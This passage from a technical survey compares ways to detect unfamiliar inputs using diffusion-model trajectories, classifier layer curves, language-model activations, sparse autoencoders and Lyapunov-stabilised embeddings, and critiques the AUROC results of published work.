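| CelebA | 0.883 | 0.979 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.818 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.857 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| SVHN | 0.861 | 0.814 | 0.838 |
| None (random weights) | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Without CelebA in the test, the choice of training data makes little difference. The CelebA model's advantage comes from the pairs with faces, where it was trained on one of the two datasets. Its 0.931 therefore doesn't show that faces make a good general training set. The ImageNet model was trained on none of the test datasets, so its 0.850 is a better guide to how a single model does on new data. Heng and colleagues obtained that figure after removing an image-resizing artefact that had inflated it to 0.942.

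Using more steps to follow the path more accurately didn't help. With the CelebA model, the average was 0.929 with 5 steps, 0.931 with 10 and 0.910 with 50. If the exact shape of the path were the main signal, finer steps should have improved detection. Heng and colleagues suggest that combining six statistics makes the accuracy of each one less important.

DiffPath also has trouble with near-OOD data. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 0.590 with the CelebA model and 0.604 even with the model trained on CIFAR-10. In a test with the ImageNet model, it averaged 0.607 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while a nearest-neighbour method using a classifier's features reached 0.907. With Tiny ImageNet as the in-distribution set, DiffPath averaged 0.845 against two other near-OOD datasets and beat the four classifier-based methods in the comparison, but its model had been trained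 on ImageNet, the source of the Tiny ImageNet images.

### Photographic negatives

DiffPath-1D could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their photographic negatives (AUROC 0.500). When pixel values are scaled to run from −1 to 1, the negative of an image x is −x. If the network treats x and −x symmetrically, the path from −x is the path from x with every sign reversed. The velocities and accelerations then change sign too, and squaring them removes the difference.

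The six statistics raised the AUROC to 0.994 because sums of first and third powers keep the sign. These sums can also help when the model's centre lies halfway between two Gaussians, one familiar and one unfamiliar. If each coordinate of the familiar centre is slightly above the model's, each coordinate of the unfamiliar centre is slightly below it, and both centres are 10 units from the model's, the sum of x − c averages about +554 for familiar data and −554 for unfamiliar data, with a standard deviation of 55.

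But these sums ignore where in the image each value occurs. If one Gaussian is shifted up in the left half of the image and down in the right half, and the other is shifted the opposite way, the first and third powers cancel within each image, and all six statistics have the same distribution for both Gaussians. On real images, the extra statistics raised the twelve-pair average from 0.822 to 0.931 with the CelebA model and from 0.806 to 0.850 with the ImageNet model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, they lowered the ImageNet model's score from 0.965 with the single statistic to 0.856 with all six.

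*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi et al., 2025) introduces DiffPathV2, which restores spatial structure. The method measures errors in the score function along the denoising trajectory and weights them by SSIM, the structural similarity measure, again without training a new model for each task. Abdi and colleagues report near-perfect results on some benchmarks and considerable room for improvement on others.

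### Comparing slope with curvature

Following a path requires the steps to run one after another. SCOPED, a detector from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, instead examines the log-density around one or two noisy copies of the input. Its statistic is

T(y) = ‖∇ log p_σ(y)‖² / (−tr H(y)),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_σ and tr, the trace, adds up its diagonal entries. The numerator measures how steep the log-density is, and the denominator how strongly it curves downwards.

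The two are equal on average over familiar data because their difference is ∇²p_σ/p_σ, and its average over p_σ is the integral of ∇²p_σ, which is zero. In high dimensions, T may therefore be close to 1 for most familiar inputs. For N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions with almost no added noise, T is ‖x‖²/3,072, which is within a few hundredths of 1 for nearly all samples. For samples of N(0, 0.25 I), it is close to 0.25. T therefore separates these two Gaussians, which likelihood ranks in the wrong order, as long as the detector flags values that are too low as well as too high.

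Real networks don't reliably give values near 1, so SCOPED fits a density to T on familiar images at two noise levels, 1 and 300, and takes the larger of the two scores. Computing the whole matrix H would take a great deal of compute, but multiplying it on both sides by a random vector of +1s and −1s gives its trace on average. One such product takes about as much compute as a forward evaluation, so the full detector needs the equivalent of about four evaluations, which can run in parallel.

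Using a CelebA model, SCOPED averaged 0.892 over nine dataset pairs, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SCOPED scored 0.477, slightly worse than chance.

Some of SCOPED's design choices are hard to justify from the theory. For example, it multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the score function's entries, which the Gaussian derivation doesn't call for. This sign depends roughly on whether the denoiser brightens or darkens the image. At noise levels 1 and 300, the sign factor raised the average AUROC from 0.870 to 0.892, but the changes for individual dataset pairs were large. AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.961 for CelebA against CIFAR-100 and fell from 0.863 to 0.468 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

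The noise level matters just as much. With a single level, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.280 at level 200 and 0.867 at level 300. Barkley and colleagues chose their levels using only familiar data, by measuring how much of the image survived the noise. This avoids tuning on the test data, but it did not reveal that level 200 would reverse the ranking.

Barkley and colleagues also tested SCOPED on records of simulated robots. It perfectly separated a humanoid's standing from its walking, and also two controllers trained on the same task that differed only in their random seeds. The second result shows that the statistic is sensitive, but an operator who wants to know whether a robot is doing the right task would count flagging that difference as a false alarm.

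### Symmetry of the noise estimate

If a distribution gives an image and its mirror image the same density, its score function has a matching symmetry. For a flip, rotation or shift g with p(gx) = p(x), the chain rule gives

∇ log p(gx) = g ∇ log p(x).

Flipping the image and then computing the score function should therefore give the same result as computing the score function first and then flipping its output. *GEPC* (group-equivariant posterior consistency, 2026) tests how well a pretrained diffusion model satisfies this condition across several transformations and noise levels. It argues that the network learns the symmetry around its training data but may break it elsewhere, so a larger mismatch indicates an unfamiliar input.

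Such a test needs a network that is only approximately symmetric. If the architecture enforced the symmetry exactly, the mismatch would be zero for every input, familiar or not. The test also can't detect an unfamiliar input in a region where the network happens to extrapolate symmetrically.

### The spread of possible clean images

EigenScore, by Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image behind a noisy one. An identity from 1961 extends the variance formula from the two-point example to a covariance matrix:

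Cov[x | y] = σ² J_D(y),

where J_D is the Jacobian of the denoiser. The largest eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances in the directions in which the clean image is least certain. EigenScore adds up the largest few, averages over several draws of noise, standardises the result at each noise level using familiar images, and sums over levels.

It never has to compute the full Jacobian. It moves the noisy image a small distance c forwards and backwards along a direction v and measures how much the denoiser's output changes:

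λ ≈ (σ²/2c) ‖D(y + cv) − D(y − cv)‖.

Using the output change as the next direction and repeating the process turns v towards the direction of greatest uncertainty.

EigenScore averaged 0.869 over twelve pairs, while the next best method, DDPM-OOD, averaged 0.817. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, EigenScore scored 0.884, compared with 0.618 for DDPM-OOD and 0.554 for DiffPath. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it scored only 0.652. Using the largest eigenvalue alone worked about as well as using the largest three. Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels and the averaging method on validation data. With one fixed setting, the twelve-pair average fell to 0.834.

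They argue that this signal always ranks unfamiliar inputs correctly on average, because an ideal denoiser for the wrong distribution makes larger errors than one for the right distribution. That argument compares different denoisers on the same input, whereas a detector compares different inputs using the same denoiser. Javid and colleagues, including Shoushtari, later proved that unfamiliar inputs can have lower error than familiar ones when the denoiser is fixed.

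The covariance itself can also fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar data. For familiar data from N(0, I), the ideal denoiser is D(y) = y/(1 + σ²), which has the same Jacobian everywhere, so every eigenvalue of the covariance is σ²/(1 + σ²) for every input. EigenScore therefore cannot distinguish N(0, 0.25 I) from the familiar data, but SCOPED can. In the two-point example, however, the uncertainty is higher for the unfamiliar input between the clusters. EigenScore is suited to detecting inputs that the denoiser could resolve in several ways, which may be why it does well on CIFAR-100 images that resemble more than one CIFAR-10 class.

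The Gaussian case also contradicts a lemma in the paper, which states that every eigenvalue approaches σ² under very heavy noise. The eigenvalues instead approach 1, the variance of the data, because the noisy image no longer contains any information to narrow down which familiar image it came from. The practical advice still holds, since the eigenvalues become the same for all inputs and heavy noise levels therefore don't help detection.

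Averages from different papers aren't directly comparable. On the same nine dataset pairs, DiffPath averages 0.918 in Barkley and colleagues' table and 0.813 in Shoushtari and colleagues'. Most of the difference comes from SVHN against CelebA, which scores 0.979 in the first table and 0.328 in the second. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) argues that conclusions from such comparisons can depend on the choice of diffusion model and computing budget, and proposes a shared protocol.

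### Proteins and the molecules they bind

Trajectory statistics have also worked on data other than images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) applies them to protein-ligand complexes, in which a small molecule sits in a pocket of a protein. Programs that predict how strongly the two bind can be unreliable for kinds of protein that were not in their training data.

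A complex consists of continuous atom positions and discrete atom types. Graber and colleagues represent each type as a point on a sphere, so that one diffusion process can add noise to both. They trained the model on PDBbind, a database of 19,443 complexes, after removing seven whole protein families, including the HIV proteases. They used these families as the unfamiliar data, along with two test sets closer to the training data.

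The path to noise also gives a likelihood, through a continuous version of the volume correction in normalizing flows:

log p(x) = log p_noise(y_end) + ∫ ∇·v dσ,

where v is the velocity. This likelihood ranked eight of the nine test sets as expected, and it was related to the errors of a separate program that predicts binding strength. But its values overlapped heavily with those of the training data. It also rated one held-out family, whose interactions were simple, as familiar, much as CIFAR-10 models do with house numbers.

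Graber and colleagues then added 18 statistics of the path, such as how directly it reaches the noise, how much energy the flow uses and how sensitive the velocity is to small changes. The combined detector separated familiar from unfamiliar complexes much better and correctly flagged the simple family.

They attribute this to the network's lack of training far from the data, where its velocities become erratic and the paths wander. This explanation differs from that of Heng and colleagues' theorem, which assumes ideal models. In the Gaussian examples, an ideal model sends every unfamiliar input along a smooth path. If detection actually depends on erratic paths, a network that extrapolates more smoothly could generate better samples but be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

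### Flow-matching models

That possibility is the concern of Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*. Flow matching is a way of training generative models that has replaced standard diffusion in many applications. It draws a noise sample n and a data sample x, connects them with the straight line

y_t = (1 − t) n + t x,

and trains a network to predict the velocity x − n from y_t and t. Robots and weather forecasts use conditional versions, which also receive a condition c, such as the current state of the atmosphere, and generate an outcome that should follow from it.

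Tsakonas and colleagues want to detect unfamiliar conditions. They cite the weather model FourCastNet, which was trained without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 and then predicted mild weather when a category 5 storm was approaching. They argue that DiffPath cannot detect such conditions because it was designed for unconditional models and because flow-matching paths are so smooth that the geometric signal disappears.

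They also prove a bound on how quickly the signal can appear as the condition c changes. Let the excess energy be the average squared difference between the network's velocity and the straight-line velocity u. If the network's velocity never exceeds M in length and changes by at most K times any change in c, the excess energy changes by at most 2K(M + ‖u‖) times the change in c. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which have small K, so a slightly unfamiliar condition produces almost as direct a path as a familiar one. The bound is weaker for very unfamiliar conditions, because it allows a larger change in excess energy as c moves further from familiar values.

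The argument about smoothness is weaker for models without conditions. The straight lines used in training cross each other, so the network learns their average velocity at each point, and the paths it generates still curve, as Tsakonas and colleagues acknowledge. The velocity also contains the same information as a denoiser's output. If V(y_t) is the average of x − n given y_t, then

y_t + (1 − t) V(y_t)

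is the average clean image given y_t, which is exactly what the ideal denoiser returns. A detector could therefore convert the output of such a flow-matching model, compute MSMA or DiffPath statistics from it, and get the same results as with an equally good diffusion model. A straighter path leaves less to detect only for scores that measure the bending of the path itself.

For conditional models, Tsakonas and colleagues change the training instead of the score. Their method, Diverging Flows, makes invalid conditions by altering valid ones, and penalises the network unless its velocity for an invalid condition c′ is farther from the straight line than its velocity for the valid condition c. One of the two penalties is

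max(0, ‖u − v(c)‖ − ‖u − v(c′)‖ + m),

where m is the required margin. The other does the same for direction. At test time, the detection score is the average distance between the generated path and the straight line joining its two ends. They report that this detects invalid conditions in weather forecasting and image style transfer without making the predictions worse.

The method trains the network to produce the signal that DiffPath looks for, but the penalties apply only to the altered conditions used in training. An invalid condition of a very different kind may still produce a smooth path to a plausible answer.

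## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from dynamics in classifiers and language models

Classifiers and language models can't repeatedly reconstruct an input the way an autoencoder can. A classifier turns an image into a list of class probabilities, and a language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Neither output has the right format to be the next input. Appending a token to the text and running the language model again extends the text instead of reconstructing it.

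One way around the problem is to train a decoder for the network's features, like the decoders Fumero and colleagues used with DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Other detectors train a small autoencoder on the network's internal activations, follow the input through the layers, or attach a second system with its own dynamics. The detection results below all come from running the classifier or language model normally, without repeated reconstruction. The one experiment that feeds a language model's output back into it did not test detection.

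### A curve through a classifier's layers

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reduce each layer of a classifier to one number and treat the sequence as a curve. For every layer ℓ and class y, they average the features of the training images to get a prototype μ. A test image with features z_ℓ and class probabilities p_y then gets the value

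d_ℓ(x) = Σ_y p_y ‖z_ℓ‖ cos(z_ℓ, μ_ℓ,y).

The value at each layer is large when the features are strong and point the same way as the prototype of the predicted class. Dividing each value by its maximum over the training images puts the layers on a common scale. The scaled values across layers form a curve, and the detection score is the negative inner product of this curve with the average training curve.

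With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method's AUROC averaged 0.945 over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.930 for the best of twelve other methods. With a vision transformer, it averaged 0.868, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance at a single layer, which averaged 0.882. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the method scored 0.990 against SVHN and 0.894 against CIFAR-100, where nearest neighbours scored 0.898.

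Using all the layers helped most with textures. In a test with another network, DenseNet-121, using the full curve instead of the second-to-last layer alone raised the AUROC on Textures from 0.907 to 0.975, but lowered it on iNaturalist from 0.952 to 0.928.

This score ignores the order of the layers, even though the method is described in terms of trajectories. Shuffling the layers in the same way for the test image and the reference leaves the inner product unchanged. The score can also miss a curve of the wrong shape. If the average training curve is (0.5, 0.5), a test curve of (1, 0) gets the same score as one that matches the average. Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that their score is equivalent to a linear model of the layer values. General outlier detectors, which can respond to an unusual shape, did worse on the same curves. A one-class support vector machine averaged 0.870, compared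 with 0.924 for the inner product.

### Volatility in mathematical reasoning

The order of the layers does matter in the detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. A language model first generates an answer to a maths problem. At each layer ℓ, the detector averages the vectors of the answer's tokens to get y_ℓ, then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance f(y_ℓ) from the familiar data at that layer. The trajectory volatility (TV) score is the average change in this distance between adjacent layers:

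s = (1/L) Σ |f(y_ℓ) − f(y_ℓ₋₁)|.

Distances of 1, 3, 2 and 6 give a score of 7/3, but the same distances in rising order give 5/3. If the distance rises at every layer, the sum is the last distance minus the first, so the distances in between don't affect it.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, and held out 240 of them for testing. Five other sets of word problems served as near-OOD data, and five branches of harder mathematics, such as geometry and precalculus, served as far-OOD data. With Llama2-7B, the TV score averaged 0.988 on the far sets, compared with 0.856 for the best baseline, and 0.926 on the near sets, compared with 0.603. The Mahalanobis distance of the output embedding alone scored 0.445 on the near sets, which made it useless for detecting them.

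A smoothed version of the score is much less reliable. It improved GPT2-XL's far-OOD result from 0.935 to 0.965, but Llama2-7B's near-OOD result fell to 0.570, even though Wang and colleagues reported the best of five smoothing settings.

They attribute the result to what they call pattern collapse. Mathematical answers use very few distinct tokens (58 on average, in samples of about 5,400), so the final representations cluster together and only the paths to them differ. In Llama2-7B, the representations of familiar and unfamiliar problems changed little up to about the 20th of 32 layers. After that, those of familiar problems stabilized again within a few layers, while those of unfamiliar problems kept changing.

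The theorem behind this account is weak, so the case for the score rests on the experiments. The theorem assumes that the layers' embeddings are independent, although each layer builds on the one before. It then compares, with and without collapse, the probability that two samples differ in volatility. That probability is 1 in both cases, because two continuous quantities are almost never exactly equal. Even a correct version would show only that samples differ from one another, not that unfamiliar ones are more volatile.

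### Text length and backward rankings

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) adapted the TV score to use the input text instead of a generated answer. He also adapted D²HScore, which measures how widely the token vectors spread and how they drift across layers. His own score is a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine features of the path, such as how sharply its direction changes between layers. Since spam and ordinary messages differ in length, he compared results on all texts with results on length-matched samples. The AUROCs below are for Qwen3-0.6B.

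| Unfamiliar texts | D²H, all | D²H, matched | TV, all | TV, matched | Nine features, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.311 | 0.411 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.850 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.395 | 0.415 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.848 |

Matching for length removed almost all of D²H's apparent success but improved the TV score, so length can hide a real signal as well as create a false one. Matching also changes which texts remain in the test, and only 30% of the spam data remained after matching in the nine-feature analysis.

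The reversals on toxic text and hate speech occur because a group's low spread can outweigh its centre's greater distance from the reference. A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. On held-out data, the centre term was 0.38 higher for hate speech than for ordinary tweets, but the spread term was 2.08 lower, so hate speech had the smaller average squared distance. The narrow Gaussian inside a wide one ranks as too familiar for the same reason.

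The features were informative, since a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 on the held-out tweets, compared with 0.444 for the distance. Artificially equalising the spread raised the distance's AUROC to 0.545 for hate speech but lowered it from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, so it is not a general fix.

The pattern held across five models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, but not across all datasets. In ten further evaluations, five AUROCs were clearly above chance, including 0.792 for DBpedia, and none was clearly below it. Saghir's results also do not refute the TV score in its original setting, where a fine-tuned model generates answers to maths problems. "Unfamiliar" means something different here, since a language model has probably seen plenty of toxic text in training. Still, his results are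 a reason to repeat the maths experiment with answers matched for length.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) and *ICR Probe* (2025) also track changes between layers, but they do so to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. A model can hallucinate about a familiar subject, so success at detecting hallucinations is not evidence of OOD detection. *Domain Restriction via SAE Multi-Layer Transitions* is closer to OOD detection because it aims to recognise requests outside a service's intended scope. It learns how interpretable features change from layer to layer, and reports good separation with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters.

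### Looping a language model

A language model's last layer produces vectors of the same size as the embeddings that enter its first layer, so the output can go back in as input if the loop skips the final token-picking step. Fumero and colleagues ran this loop 300 times for each of 1,000 texts, using Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2. The change between successive passes shrank, and the vectors stayed bounded.

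They call this evidence preliminary, and it shows less than the autoencoder experiments. If the loop includes the model's final normalisation layer, the vectors stay bounded simply because that layer limits their length. More importantly, training a language model doesn't encourage its last layer to reproduce its first, so where the loop settles may have little to do with the training texts. Comparing the paths of familiar and unfamiliar texts would be a simple next experiment.

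### Reconstructing a language model's activations

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct route. They encode an activation vector x from inside the model into a much longer code z, in which most entries are zero, and reconstruct it as Dz. Each nonzero entry is an active feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the reconstruction error with a penalty for rare features:

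s(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/m + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i).

Here m is the median error on the training data, and p_i is the fraction of training examples that activate feature i. A feature active on 1% of training examples adds about 4.6 times its strength to the score, while a feature active on half of them adds nothing.

It is hard to find text that is certain to be unfamiliar to a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small one on simple stories without typos. Misspelling every word activated nearly 30% more features. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569, or about 8%. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training data. The score therefore responds to unfamiliar text, but moderate shifts are hard to detect with it. On the texts with 20% typos, its correlations with Mahalanobis distance and entropy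 were below 0.09 in absolute value, so it measures something different from them, though it isn't necessarily a better detector.

In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features grew with the number of typos. Suresh and colleagues also treat successful jailbreaks as unfamiliar inputs. Of the 100 features most correlated with jailbreak success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. Choosing features this way makes some difference inevitable, and the comparison includes no ordinary prompts.

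Sparse autoencoders leave some reconstruction error even on familiar text. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* discusses an earlier finding that this error approaches a constant above zero as the code gets wider. A detector therefore has to look for an increase over that constant. *Sparsity as a Key*, which uses vision transformers, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also apply sparse autoencoders to OOD detection.

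Suresh and colleagues reconstruct each activation only once. Repeating the pass would be easy, and Fumero and colleagues suggest studying the resulting dynamics.

### Hopfield energy

A Hopfield network stores patterns as attractors, so it can supply the dynamics that a classifier lacks. In the modern version by Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), the stored patterns x_i can be a classifier's features for its training images. An update replaces a query ξ with a weighted average of the patterns, with weights proportional to exp(β x_i·ξ). The updates lower an energy,

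E(ξ) = ½‖ξ‖² − (1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·ξ),

and a detector can use this energy, or just its second term, as a score.

If all the patterns have the same length, the update is exactly the best denoiser for them at noise variance 1/β. The energy is then −(1/β) times the log-density of the noisy patterns, plus a constant. Storing −1 and +1 with β = 2 gives the map tanh(2ξ) from the two-point example. The energy is −0.51 at the familiar input 1 and −0.35 at the unfamiliar input 0, so the ranking is correct even though 0 is a fixed point. With β = 0.25, the values are −2.40 and −2.77, and the ranking reverses. The choice of β matters just as the noise level does for a diffusion model.

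Computing the energy takes no updates, so a detector that uses it this way estimates a density from stored features instead of scoring a trajectory. SHE, a 2023 detector by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, goes further by storing only the average feature vector of each class. It scores an input by the inner product of the input's feature vector and the stored average for the predicted class.

### Separate stable points

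Mirzaei and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, train the attached dynamics specifically for detection. Their aim is to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to fool the detector. Their method, AROS, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on familiar images, including adversarially altered ones, and keep its encoder.
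2. Fit a Gaussian to each class's features, and sample points of very low density from it to serve as fake unfamiliar features.
3. Train a neural differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), so that both kinds of features lie at stable points.
4. Feed the end state to a final layer that separates the two kinds, and use its probability for "unfamiliar" as the detection score.

A point z* is an equilibrium if h(z*) = 0. It is stable if every eigenvalue of h's Jacobian there has a negative real part, since small displacements then die away. It is easier to train for a sufficient condition, which requires each diagonal entry to be negative and its absolute value to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (0.5, −1) satisfies this, and its eigenvalues are about −0.63 and −2.37. The training loss penalises violations of the condition and any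 movement of the training features. The distance travelled should therefore be small for both kinds, and AROS doesn't use this distance.

The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The attack can change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, raising the scores of familiar images and lowering those of unfamiliar ones.

| Detector | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CATEX (not trained against attacks) | 0.883 | 0.008 |
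| RODEO (trained against attacks) | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| AROS without the stability terms | 0.814 | 0.176 |
| AROS without adversarial training of the encoder | 0.901 | 0.567 |
| AROS with random noise as fake features | 0.853 | 0.765 |

The stability terms make the largest difference to robustness. Over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS averaged 0.820 without an attack and 0.740 under attack. CATEX averaged 0.912 and 0.023, so AROS was more robust but scored lower on ordinary images. A stronger attack lowered AROS's score further on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, to 0.764.

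Stability gives only local protection. If the diagonal condition held along the whole line between two equilibria, they would be the same point, much as a contraction can have only one fixed point. The condition must therefore fail somewhere between the familiar and unfamiliar points, and a large enough perturbation can move an input from one side to the other. The fake features also determine where the unfamiliar points lie, and real unfamiliar images may land elsewhere.

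## How trajectory detectors compare with likelihood, reconstruction error and single internal readings

Published comparisons differ on which of these detectors is best. The table shows results from Heng and colleagues, who introduced DiffPath, and from Javid and colleagues, who introduced DUO. The last two columns show averages over the nine dataset pairs that both papers tested.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Heng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Javid and colleagues | Nine pairs, Heng and colleagues | Nine pairs, Javid and colleagues |
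|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.652 | 0.618 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.390 | 0.944 | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.729 | 0.918 | 0.813 |

Over the nine pairs, Heng and colleagues rank DiffPath first, then LMD, then DDPM-OOD. Javid and colleagues rank them in the opposite order, with LMD and DiffPath almost tied. The choice of test images can't explain gaps this large. Javid and colleagues test on 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images, so the standard error is about 0.02 when the AUROC is near 0.5 and smaller when the AUROC is higher.

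### Where the disagreements come from

The diffusion model is the most likely cause of the gap between the two papers' DiffPath scores. Both used models trained on CelebA, but Heng and colleagues' model had 4,000 discrete noise steps, while Javid and colleagues used EDM, a newer design that accepts any noise level. Rouzoumka and colleagues tested their own version of DiffPath on CelebA models of both kinds. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it scored 0.952 with discrete steps and 0.817 with EDM, a gap nearly as large as the one between the two papers. The density fitted to the six path statistics may also matter. Heng and colleagues tried several numbers of mixture components and covariance types but don't specify how they chose among them.

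The distance measure is the first thing to check in a DDPM-OOD result. On this pair, the original detector scored 0.979 with pixel and perceptual distance combined, but 0.402 with pixel error alone. The table's 0.944 is close to the combined score, and its 0.390 is close to the pixel-only score. The pixel-only match may be a coincidence, since Heng and colleagues describe the method as perceptual and used official code where they could. Rouzoumka and colleagues' version definitely compares only pixels, and it scored 0.132 and 0.124 on two networks.

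The two likelihood results hardly seem to measure the same thing. Heng and colleagues used a public CIFAR-10 model's built-in likelihood calculation and found the usual asymmetry, 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.990 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Javid and colleagues report 0.545 and 0.635. A sign error can't explain the difference, although the papers use opposite signs for the detection score. Reversing 0.091 gives 0.909, and reversing 0.545 gives 0.455. The same check rules out a sign error for the other three detectors.

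Resizing doesn't affect the comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN, whose images are the same size, but it can invalidate others. Heng and colleagues' ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they at first enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them, and shrank CelebA photographs, which did not. DiffPath then scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. When they shrank the CelebA photographs to 32 pixels first and then enlarged both sets, the score fell to 0.502, because DiffPath had been separating the two sets by blur.

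A similar artefact may explain why DiffPath scores 0.993 on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet in the DUO paper, when the averages that Heng and colleagues report imply about 0.63. Tiny ImageNet pictures have to be shrunk to 32 pixels, while CIFAR-10 pictures are already that size. The two papers also used different models, so this is only a suspicion. But an artefact could also explain why, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, DiffPath scores 0.618 on LSUN and 0.911 on iSUN, even though both are sets of scene photographs.

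### A protocol that fixes the network

Rouzoumka and colleagues respond to such problems with a "backbone-equated" protocol, in which all the detectors being compared use the same trained diffusion network (the backbone), the same image preparation and the same split into reference and test images. The protocol also counts how many times each detector runs the network per image.

Matching the noise takes more care, because step 100 of one network may add more noise than step 100 of another. If the noisy image is ax + bε, the protocol describes its noise level by

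λ = log(a²/b²),

and converts λ into whatever number each network expects. At λ = 5, for instance, b is about 8% of a. When Rouzoumka and colleagues deliberately mismatched the levels, detection scores drifted, and large mismatches lowered AUROC.

Their main test uses CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the familiar set and pairs each with the other two plus CIFAR-100 and Textures, which makes 12 pairs. It uses two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with discrete noise steps and one EDM. When CelebA is the familiar set, a detector's only information about faces therefore comes from reference statistics. This setup favors DiffPath, which was built to reuse one network, over DDPM-OOD and MSMA, which were designed for a network trained on the familiar data.

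### One reading from inside the network

The detector that Rouzoumka and colleagues propose, canonical feature snapshots (CFS), doesn't use the denoised image at all. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network whose encoder shrinks the image into a small map of features and whose decoder expands it again. CFS reads those features:

1. Add a little noise to the image (λ = 5) and run the network once.
2. Record the output of one late decoder block and, in the main version, one deep encoder block.
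3. Reduce each channel of a block to two numbers, its mean and its standard deviation over the image.
4. Compare these numbers with their means μ_j and variances v_j on familiar training images.

For a block that yields d numbers z_1 to z_d, the score is

s(x) = (1/d) Σ_j (z_j − μ_j)²/v_j,

and with two blocks CFS averages the two scores. Familiar images average about 1. If unfamiliar images shift each number by δ_j on average and leave its variance alone, they average 1 + (1/d) Σ δ_j²/v_j. The score ignores correlations between the numbers, which keeps it simple but isn't optimal.

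Rouzoumka and colleagues choose the blocks without unfamiliar data by looking for outputs that vary a lot between familiar images but little between noise draws on the same image. On the discrete-step network, the pair of blocks chosen this way averaged 0.886, compared with 0.895 for the best pair in hindsight.

The table gives average AUROCs over the 12 pairs, including a repeat of the test with networks trained on CelebA.

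| Detector | Forward evaluations | Discrete steps, CIFAR-10 | EDM, CIFAR-10 | Discrete steps, CelebA | EDM, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS, two blocks | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| CFS, decoder block only | 1 | 0.886 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
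| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |

CFS leads in every column but not on every pair of datasets. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it scored 0.524 and 0.468 with the networks trained on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing, and 0.907 and 0.957 with the networks trained on CelebA. Like DiffPath, it does much better on faces when its network has trained on them.

### How far to trust the rivals' scores

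Rouzoumka and colleagues reimplemented all the competing methods from public code and made substantial changes. They left the perceptual distance out of DDPM-OOD and changed the input to MSMA. The original MSMA measures the network's noise estimate for the clean image, but their version adds noise to the image first. For a CIFAR-sized image, the added noise has a length of about 55 regardless of what the image shows, and a good noise estimate has roughly the same length, so the measurement may contain little information about the image.

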